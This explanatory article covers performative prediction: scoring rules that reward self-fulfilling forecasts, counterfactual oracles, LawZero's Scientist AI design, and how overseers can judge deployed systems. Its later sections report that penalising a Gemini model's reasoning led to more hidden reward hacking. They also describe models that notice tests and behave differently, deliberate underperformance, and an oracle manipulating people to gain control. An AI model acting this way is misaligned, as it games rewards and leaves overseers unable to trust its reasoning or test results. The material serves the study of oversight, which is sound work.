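A scoring rule assigns points to a forecast based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters who can't affect the outcome do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. As in the coin example, the average error for an event with probability f and a report of p is

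f(1 − f) + (p − f)².

A forecaster without influence can't change the first term, so the best report is p = f. With influence, f depends on p, and exaggeration can lower the first term, as it did for the coin. Setting the slope of the error to zero gives

p − f(p) = s(p − ½),

where s is the number of points by which the event's probability rises for each point added to the forecast. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, it can therefore match the probability it brings about only if s is zero or the report is exactly ½.

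Suppose diners read a forecast of a new restaurant's chance of surviving its first year, and stay away if they expect it to close. In this example, 60% (an invented number) is the only forecast that is accurate after diners react to it.

| Influence (s) | Best-scoring forecast | Actual chance of survival | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 |
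| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The honest forecast of 60% has an error of 0.24 in every row. In the last row, the forecaster scores best by announcing that the restaurant is certain to survive, although one in five such restaurants will close. This exaggeration happens to help the restaurant, but if the honest forecast had been 40%, the best-scoring forecast would have been 0%, and the chance of survival would have fallen to 20%.

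Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. For each rule, there is a response with a single fixed point and another forecast that scores better than that point. They also show that if the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the chance that the best-scoring report is exactly honest is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

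They also limit how dishonest the best report can be. It differs from the probabilities it brings about by at most

L_f L_G / γ,

where L_f is the strength of the forecast's influence, L_G is the most that an honest forecaster's average score can change per unit of change in the probabilities, and γ measures how sharply the rule penalises misreporting. If L_f is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most this limit divided by 1 − L_f. With squared error and a yes-or-no question, an influence of 0.1 can make the best report wrong by at most five percentage points.

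### Two outcomes and more than two

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing another strictly proper rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. If the influence is at most 0.5 and the designer wants errors below about 0.7 percentage points, their formula makes the penalty for a small misreport about 360 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. They compare such rules to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in another. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. They prove that every rule that guarantees errors this small has similarly uneven stakes.

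These rules also reward some honest forecasts more than others. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, a score that grows with the forecast probability of a run is highest for 90%. The designer could reverse this by defining the event as the bank's survival, but that means deciding in advance which outcome is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the prediction's influence is weak, the error shrinks no faster than the influence does.

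To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random functions for how a forecast changes the probabilities of five outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them within their time limit. On average, these forecasts were 0.100 away from the probabilities they brought about and 0.152 away from the fixed point. A distance of 0.1 would mean, for example, that one outcome's probability was seven percentage points too high and another's seven too low. Real readers may respond to forecasts much less than these random functions do, so the figures give little idea of how far a real forecaster would exaggerate.

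The forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate because it chooses the forecast and the forecast's consequences together. Ordinary retraining doesn't involve this joint choice, so any forecast it settles on is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also produce nearly honest forecasts if each trader has little weight.

Another remedy is to remove the reward for predictability from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probability it caused. For a yes-or-no question, two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast are enough, because the average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − f)², where p is the forecast and f is the probability it caused. If the forecaster publishes the same figure for two similar restaurants, the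 average penalty is 0 for the honest 60% and 0.04 for the 100% that did best before. All honest forecasts score equally well, so the score doesn't favour any of them for its effects. But the method needs at least two outcomes that respond to the same forecast in the same way, which a single national election doesn't provide.

### Making predictors compete

A forecaster can also give a separate forecast for each action the reader might take, as in the pandemic example with and without social distancing. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that this guarantees a correct forecast is possible when the forecast affects the outcome only through that action. If some people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, separating the two policies no longer guarantees this.

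Even when it is enough, the reader can observe the outcome of only one action, and the forecaster can influence which one. Suppose a charity can run programme A, which has a 50% chance of success, or programme B, which has a 25% chance. It picks the programme with the better forecast and pays the forecaster by the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. An honest forecaster leads the charity to choose A and averages −0.69. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 20% chance leads it to choose B, which is easier to predict because it usually fails, and averages −0.56. Nobody discovers the lie because A is never run. Othman and Sandholm published this example, without the charity, in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem when a single forecaster advises a reader who always picks the action with the best forecast.

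*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids this result by using two or more predictors. Each predictor's final score is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. If the charity ends up with a more predictable programme, every predictor's own score rises and the gain cancels out.

Suppose one of two predictors lies and the other is honest, and the charity acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each programme. The liar would end up with 0 if it were honest. If it gives A a 20% chance, the charity still runs A because the other predictor gives it 50%, and the liar ends up with −0.22. If it instead gives B a 60% chance, the charity runs B, and the liar ends up with −0.25. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the charity picks the better programme and all the forecasts for that programme are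 honest. He also proves that only zero-sum scoring can guarantee this. In toy experiments, training on zero-sum scores removed manipulation that models had already learned faster than just removing the incentive to manipulate did.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real predictors make mistakes, and a reader who trusts the most favourable forecast will tend to choose whatever someone has overrated. The charity could average the forecasts instead, and Hudson shows that this works for two predictors. With three or more, they might all underrate the best programme, and none could correct the average alone.

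Competition also works only if forecasts affect the outcome solely through the reader's choice. If the public reads them too, a predictor can gain by moving the outcome towards its own forecast and away from its rival's.

### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a very capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate people into giving it more control. Their counterfactual oracle receives rewards only when nobody reads its answer.

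Each time someone asks a question, there is a small random chance that the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise people read the answer and the reward is zero, whatever happens next. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is the scoring rule. In every case that earns a reward, the answer can't have affected the outcome, so the scoring rule works as intended and the best answer is the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads it.

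Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits, from 0 to 25, of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its usual profit. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero when predictions were hidden, but not when they were public. The table applies the profit rule to a company whose usual profit is 6.

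| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 too low |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 too low |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | None |

The oracle forecasts a profit of 6. Nothing it says can change which answer is correct, so training gives it no incentive to manipulate. But once investors read the forecast, the company earns 7.8, so the forecast is 23% too low. An investor who knows the rule could work out the 7.8, but if everyone treated that as the new forecast, profit would rise again, to 8.88.

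The self-consistent profit forecast of 10.5 is accurate after publication. But 6.3 of that profit comes from the forecast itself and only 4.2 from the company's usual business, so an oracle rewarded when its forecast matches the profit would earn its reward mostly by changing the profit. Predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast avoids this incentive, but readers can't learn from such a forecast what will happen once they have read it.

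A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still be what a reader needs. A government deciding whether to impose social distancing wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and such a forecast comes close to that. But hospital managers planning staffing after the announcement need a forecast that includes the public's reaction.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must carry out the treatment in the hidden cases too, even though nobody has read the oracle's advice. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world where people read the second one's answer. Training uses only hidden cases, so if the developer hides one answer in 100, only that one improves the oracle.

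Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of safe answers. People always read its answer, so choosing a prediction can still make that prediction come true. The short list limits how much the answer can persuade anyone, but doesn't make the prediction independent of its effects.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants a predictor that can account for its own effects without gaining from them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the difficulty in *The Scientist AI*. A predictor that ignores its influence will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions.

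*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a technical design with requirements and proofs, but not a finished system. The core of the design, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training moves these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating a broad set of starting beliefs on a fixed dataset. Most text enters the dataset as a record of who said what. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that someone made the claim. The designers hope that the Predictor will then explain people's statements without imitating the goals behind them.

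LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* warns against giving a predictor an incentive like that of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then loses it on purpose. Its remedy is consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never favours a predictor for what its outputs cause. Developers may penalise the Predictor for disagreeing with what the fixed dataset implies, but they may not reward it for the results of its released answers or choose between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after deployment. The last restriction rules out the kind of outer loop that revealed hidden incentives in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

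Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance formally by relabelling possible futures in ways that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. Such training can't favour one of two equally probable futures over the other.

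Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecast probability of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, the actual probability equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could push the marker towards position +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. But an invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images. If it forecasts 75% at position +5, it must forecast 25% at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10.

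The same symmetry allows the predictor to push the marker towards 0, by forecasting 25% when the marker is right of 0 and 75% when it is left of it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that the protection depends on the starting probabilities and on how many such symmetries exist. Real outcomes rarely have an exact mirror image, so it is hard to know how much the formal condition would rule out in a market or an election. Bengio and colleagues require the condition only of the training process, since an imperfect predictor can favour one side by mistake, and they say the condition is difficult to check by observing a model's behaviour.

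### From a prediction to a released answer

The Predictor also learns to predict what would happen if the system published a particular number. It treats the publication as an intervention, an action imposed from outside, and no training signal passes back from the predicted consequences to the choice of answer. For the company that would earn 6, a well-trained Predictor would predict that publishing 6 leads to 7.8 and that publishing 10.5 leads to 10.5.

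Ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's answer about the outcome y given the known facts x, and "do" marks the intervention. Here the scaffold would find 10.5. One common objection to Scientist AI is that its forecasts must be wrong because they describe a world without the system in it. That is true of the counterfactual oracle, but this design is meant to avoid it.

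The design works only if the Predictor's answers about publication are correct. Fornasiere and colleagues write that ensuring this "remains an open problem". If every past forecast followed from the facts by a fixed rule, records can't show what a forecast of 10.5 would do. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations where predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This would give the Predictor some real examples, but investors may not react to a market forecast as people do in a small experiment.

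Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability of a harm defined by the designers, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by a set factor or more, the scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

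A predictor can also affect the world by declining to answer. Its guardrail might let it say that a procedure has a 2% chance of working, because that answer would discourage the user. A user who knows this can take "noprediction" as a sign that a procedure probably works. The designers could prevent this by having the predictor refuse every question about toxins, including those with harmless answers. Silence can also be dangerous when people need a warning, such as of a flood. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option and say that cases where it carries risk need a separate analysis.

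### Choosing among forecasts that come true

Scientist AI also needs a way to choose when several forecasts would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One rule could be to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the bank, that would mean publishing 10% instead of 60% or 90%. This seems sensible, but it is a decision about what happens to the bank.

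Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice can also be made without considering consequences, for instance by selecting the prediction that "commits the least about the future". In the bank example, that is presumably the 60% forecast, since it is closest to even odds. A run would then be more likely than not, although an equally accurate forecast would have made one unlikely. The people who chose the rule are still responsible for its effects, even though it involves no preference for an outcome.

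If no forecast would come true, the scaffold may publish the one with the smallest error. In the pandemic example, where the government acts only on forecasts above 50%, that forecast is 50%, so the government does nothing and the wave comes. A forecast of 50.1% would have been slightly less accurate but would have prevented the wave.

An auditor can at least read the scaffold's rule and object to it, whereas a preference learned during training might be hidden in a model's parameters. This is an advantage of the design, provided the people affected have some say in the rule.

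### The safety bound

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the defined harm, compared with constant silence, by more than a chosen threshold. They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training error. The theorem states that at every step of training,

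probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when training starts from random settings. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. In each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be larger. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

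Almost everything therefore depends on whether C and R are small. For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. For R, they argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misses 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

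They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, the errors could easily have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 underestimates every harm that builds up gradually. That one mistake might make it miss the harm in all 10,000 replies, and R would be at least one in 1,000 in some band, however many replies the harm required. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error would have to be rare and would tend to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned. That is plausible for a deliberate deception, which has to stay consistent across many questions, but less convincing for a blind spot, which could affect all the replies without any planning.

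Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove R is small. The safety argument also holds only if a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the same guardrail over a whole series of answers. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and these effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though each answer looked harmless on its own.

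Bengio and colleagues list many limits of their argument. It doesn't cover people who misuse correct answers, harm from uncoordinated mistakes, or hazards for which the dataset has too little information. It also doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions, several Predictors that interact, or agents built on top of a Predictor. They also concede that a Predictor might represent things internally that don't appear in its stated reasoning.

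### Consequences in the next dataset

The ban on learning from consequences applies to one training run at a time. If people later observe what a released answer caused, Bengio and colleagues allow that observation into the next run's dataset as an ordinary record. Without new data, the Predictor would become steadily more out of date.

A simpler predictor that started at 6 and then repeated the previous year's profit would gradually approach 10.5, as in ordinary retraining. It would raise profits by 75% without being rewarded for doing so. A Predictor that can determine how much of the extra profit came from its own forecasts might instead publish 10.5 in the first year, and the company would reach the same profit sooner.

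Outcomes can also influence which predictor people keep using. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from selecting future Predictors by their deployment results. A developer could obey this rule during training and still lose customers to a rival whose forecasts came true more often, partly because those forecasts changed the outcomes. Hudson lists economic competition as one way a preference for influential forecasts could arise unintentionally. Another is that a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can recognise that its answers affect what happens. The Scientist AI paper replies that such behaviour would be rare because no training signal selects it, so this reply again depends on C and R.

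### Can such a predictor be useful enough?

A predictor that never acts may also learn less about causes, like the controller that never switched on its heater. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or the scaffold can run experiments and supply the results. The Predictor then has no reason to seek out information, but someone must still decide which experiments to run and accept their effects on the people involved.

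Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports two further criticisms. The approach may be less technically sound in practice, and it may arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, and that the Predictor could be useful earlier as a guardrail on other companies' agents. He said the guarantee covers what an AI does "of its own accord", not what people use it for.

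Bengio also told Wiblin that he was extending the design to agents. A program can use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm, then take the action with the highest probability. He believes the same mathematics can make such an agent safe. The Predictor could still have no stake in its effects, but the program would choose actions for their consequences, including any effects on the data that later Predictors learn from.

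## What can an overseer conclude from a system that looks stable?

Regulators, hospital boards and safety teams usually judge systems that other people built and that are already in use. They may see a model whose error has stopped changing and whose developer reports that retraining no longer makes a difference. This is good evidence that the model is performatively stable, but even the worst available model can be stable.

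### What current data can confirm

An overseer can check stability without changing anything by training a new model on current data and comparing it with the deployed model on fresh cases. If the new model does no better, the deployed model is stable, at least against the kinds of model she tried. She can't check optimality this way, because people have responded only to the deployed model.

If a bank charges all its risky borrowers 16% interest, another year of loans would give it a more precise estimate of how many default at that interest rate, but would not show how many would have defaulted at 8%.

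Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that an overseer who knows a limit on how strongly people respond to a model can rule out some untried models. But she can't learn that limit from data collected under a single model, because measuring how strongly people respond requires comparing data from two different models. A long period of stability can therefore make a system's influence harder to estimate, since a system that never changes provides no such comparison.

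### Retraining towards the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. Deploying a model with settings θ moves every data point z to εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + γθ²/2.

A hypothetical bus company follows the same equations. If it runs θ buses and demand is z, its profit is θz − θ²/2, which is the negative of the loss when β and γ are both 1. The company owns ten buses. Each year it uses a model that treats demand as fixed at last year's level to pick the most profitable number of buses, which equals z. But fewer people take the bus when service is poor, so demand is always 0.8 times the number of buses running.

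| Year | Buses running | Profit | Profit the model expects next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cut would raise profit if demand stayed the same, but demand falls, and profit falls too. Eventually the company runs no buses and nobody wants one, so zero looks like the right number based on the data. Yet a company that always ran θ buses would earn 0.3θ² a year, so zero is the least profitable choice and ten is the most profitable.

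In general, each retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, and the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the stable model at zero, which has the highest risk of any model. For the bus company, that range is 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5, running no buses is the best choice. Above 1, the convergence theorem no longer applies, and retraining moves θ away from zero. At 1.2, the company would keep all ten buses, which is again the most profitable choice. An overseer who required guaranteed convergence would reject this system, even though the one that ended the bus service would meet the requirement.

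The theorem that limits the distance between stable and optimal models doesn't help here, because it allows a gap of 16 buses and the company has only ten.

This example proves that retraining can end at the worst model, but not that it often does. Miller and colleagues also identify safer cases. Suppose a model partway between two others never produces data with a higher loss than a matching mixture of the data from those two. If ε is also at most γ/(2β), the graph of performative risk has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck, so gradual improvements can lead to the optimal model. For some kinds of response, this is true however strong the influence is. An example is an election where the winning margin shifts in proportion to the model's settings and the forecaster uses squared error. An overseer who understands how people respond can therefore conclude much more than one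 who knows only that retraining has settled.

### Accurate predictions of bad outcomes

The bus company could have noticed that its profit was falling by comparing it with the first year's. A lender that tracks only prediction error may not notice when its borrowers become worse off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu and colleagues on "delayed impact", the long-run effect of decisions on the people they concern. A default costs the lender money and makes the borrower poorer, but the usual training loss doesn't include the harm to the borrower.

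Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. To equalize approval rates between two districts, a bank approves more applicants from the poorer one, and 65% of these extra borrowers repay, exactly as its model predicted. Their scores fall by an average of 20 points (0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 150 = −20). The model is accurate and the approval rates are equal, but the borrowers the policy was meant to help will, on average, find it harder to get another loan.

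An overseer also can't tell from stability alone whether another forecast would have come true and left people better off. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate. Suppose an overseer tests the 90% forecast by having the newspaper publish 80% once. The probability of a run becomes 82%, and further corrections bring the forecast back towards 90%, so the 90% forecast looks robust. Corrections would lead towards 10% only if the newspaper published a figure below 60%. To discover that the calmer outcome was possible, the overseer would need to know how readers respond or push the forecast much further than a cautious test would.

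### How much could the firm change?

An overseer who can't tell whether a system is optimal can still estimate how much its owner could change people's behaviour. The formal definition of performative power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here u is a participant, z(u) is that person's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm made change f. The distance can measure clicks, income, hours of viewing or anything else the overseer cares about. The maximum covers every change she decides to consider.

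Nobody can try every change, but the maximum effect is at least as large as the effect of any one change, so a single experiment gives a lower bound. That bound can be far too low if the experiment records only totals. Suppose a change leads 30% of users to click on an item they would have ignored, and stops another 20% from clicking on it. The share of users who click rises by only 10 percentage points, although half of the users behaved differently.

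To apply an experiment's result to everyone, the overseer also has to assume that one person's response doesn't depend on what other people see. This assumption is reasonable for clicks on search results, at least over a short period, but not for the routes a navigation app suggests.

Power in this sense depends on people's alternatives. In the simple market that *Performative Power* (2022) analyses, people are willing to make burdensome changes to satisfy a monopoly's algorithm. Alternatives reduce the firm's power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none, because people would leave whichever firm demanded more of them. Few real services are perfect substitutes. Someone who quits a social network leaves friends behind, so an overseer can't infer that a network has little power just because it has a competitor.

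### Moving the top search result

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much changes like these affect clicks, without control over Google's algorithm.

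The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. For each new Google search, the extension randomly displayed either the usual page or one of six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The others hid the shopping boxes, hid both the boxes and the ads at the top, or hid both and swapped the first two results. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers measured the effect of a box by comparing pages where it was visible with pages where it was hidden. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. Almost 99% were on Google and the rest on Bing.

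| Change on Google | Searches compared | Share of clicks lost by the original top result |
|---|---|---|
| Moved down one place | All | 44% |
| Moved down two places | All | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a box | 23% |
| Ads and box added | Those with a box | 44% |
| Moved down one place and box added | Those with a box | 53% |
| Moved down one place, ads and box added | Those with a box | 66% |

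The 44% in the top row is a fall from 43 clicks per 100 to 24. The 66% is much less certain, because only 3.2% of the recorded events, about 1,460 clicks, involved a page with a shopping box. That is roughly 200 clicks for each version of the page. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally or by email. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places, which suggests the results for ordinary demotions are not specific to this group.

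The experiment also shows how little a stability check can establish. In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place got the most clicks. They conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable, if the search engine uses the same rule for everyone. An overseer who looked only at clicks under the current order could have approved any of them. Google's order seemed to reflect relevance better than the others, because its top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. The researchers could see this only because they had tried the other orders.

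Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also sketch how an investigator could use such results to estimate how much traffic a rival lost. Suppose 1,000 people reach a price-comparison site through search engines.

- If 80% of them come from Google, that is 800 people.
- If the site was among the top two ordinary results for 70% of those visits, 560 remain.
- If a change costs a second-placed site a fifth less than the 66% it costs a top-placed one, the loss is about 53%. Using this lower figure for all 560 visits gives about 296 lost visitors.

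Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives a loss of about 30%. Only the 66% comes from the experiment, although the first 0.8 is close to a figure in the Commission's decision. Using the 44% loss from a simple demotion instead would give about 20%. If half of the site's visitors arrived without using a search engine, losing 30% of its search traffic would mean losing 15% of its total traffic. A 15% loss would still be serious for most businesses, so an investigator could reach the same conclusion without settling the exact number.

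### When oversight changes what it measures

People may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ignored each participant's first four days of clicks. They also kept their changes small enough that users didn't seem to notice. An experiment on Bing for the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse for users.

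Oversight can change an AI model's behaviour through training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. During one training run, Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this reasoning. The episode is part of the safety work presented in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

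If the 26% reflects an equal rise in actual hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose about fourfold, from 112 to 459. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

This was a small run that did not produce any released model, so the figures may not apply to larger runs. In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from whatever applied the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning, but it is more informative if training doesn't reward the model for making it look harmless.

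Some models can also control their written reasoning unusually well when instructed to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of them, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Consistently good test results may therefore mean only that nobody has written the test that a model would fail.

Recent models sometimes write that a task looks like a test, a puzzle or a simulation, and they may then act differently than they would in a real situation. A model might behave better if the task appears to be graded, or worse if it appears that nobody can get hurt. Google includes both awareness of evaluations and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

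Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations and 5% of tests it doesn't recognise as tests, but only 1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 3%. If a new version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.4%, although the model behaves no better in real use. More realistic tests reduce this problem, but an overseer also needs evidence from real use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

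### Evidence to ask for, and what EU law requires

An overseer needs a log of what the system predicted or displayed for each case and the information it used. If the system derived every prediction from that information by a fixed rule, she also needs some random variation, such as a holdout.

An overseer should measure outcomes that the developer didn't use in training. Thumbs-up ratings were a poor check on the GPT-4o update because training had already rewarded them, an example of Goodhart's law. Even a measure kept out of training can fail if the developer can keep submitting versions until one passes, because the test then becomes a way of selecting models. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe versions and its errors are independent, a developer who submits 20 unsafe versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The overseer should therefore also record failed attempts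 and keep some tests private.

Finally, she needs measurements from before and after each deployment, ideally with the new model released to different groups at different times. If she only compares one month with the next, she could mistake the effect of a holiday or a recession for the model's. Some measurements also have to continue long enough for slow outcomes to appear.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess whether their services create "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children, and reduce any they find. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems.

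| Evidence | Duties under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|
| Logs of predictions | Companies must keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years, but have no general duty to log every prediction |
| A holdout | None, though companies must offer an option for recommendations that doesn't use profiling |
| Separate outcome measures | Companies must consider harms beyond their own commercial goals, but the Act sets no standard measures |
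| Checks around deployment | Companies must assess risks every year and before launching features likely to affect them critically, and must pay for a yearly independent audit |

Users of the option without profiling are not a fair comparison group, because they chose it themselves, as some X users had chosen the chronological feed.

Approved researchers can request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks. Under detailed rules the Commission adopted in 2025, this data can include the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a service. This could be very useful, since companies run many such tests. But researchers can't obtain results from an experiment nobody ran, such as a comparison with a group that used no version of the recommender.

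Researchers can fill part of this gap by running their own experiments with browser extensions. But extensions can't reach most phone apps or show how video makers would respond if the algorithm changed for everyone. The Act also doesn't cover a bank's credit model or a hospital's risk scores, so overseers of those systems have to rely on other laws or on the institution's cooperation.

### Should institutions look for stability at all?

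In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) reject the search for equilibrium, at least for models that support decisions in government and other institutions. They argue that a model, the staff who use it and the people it describes keep changing one another, so the best model today may not be the best next year. They therefore think institutions should keep intervening and judge each model by whether it produces better results than their existing practice.

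One system was meant to reduce the number of people in jail before trial. Its developers compared it with the rule that court services already used to set priorities, and considered it a success because it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. Other systems estimate which police officers are at risk of harmful incidents. These systems are supposed to change how officers and supervisors behave, so removing their influence would defeat their purpose.

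The bus company supports De Unánue and Sobrino's view that stability has no value in itself, since its managers would have done better to ignore the model and keep the buses running. But an institution that keeps intervening still has to find out whether each change helped. De Unánue and Sobrino say that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A holdout can provide this comparison for the model's direct effects. They prefer to compare the model with the institution's earlier practice, but this becomes harder the longer the model is in use. After five years, few staff may remember how to apply the old rule, and the cases will have changed too, so the institution would need to keep using the old rule for a random group.

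Frequent model changes can help an institution measure a model's influence, because it can introduce each new model at different times in different offices and compare the results. But slow outcomes, such as defaults on three-year loans, may not appear before the model changes again.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar disagreement, drawn from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, a prediction's influence can be welcome if it does good. On the "mitigation" view, developers should anticipate the influence and counteract it. Khosrowi is dissatisfied with both because people may stop trusting forecasts that developers have shaped to produce good effects, and developers who counteract every effect may lose benefits.

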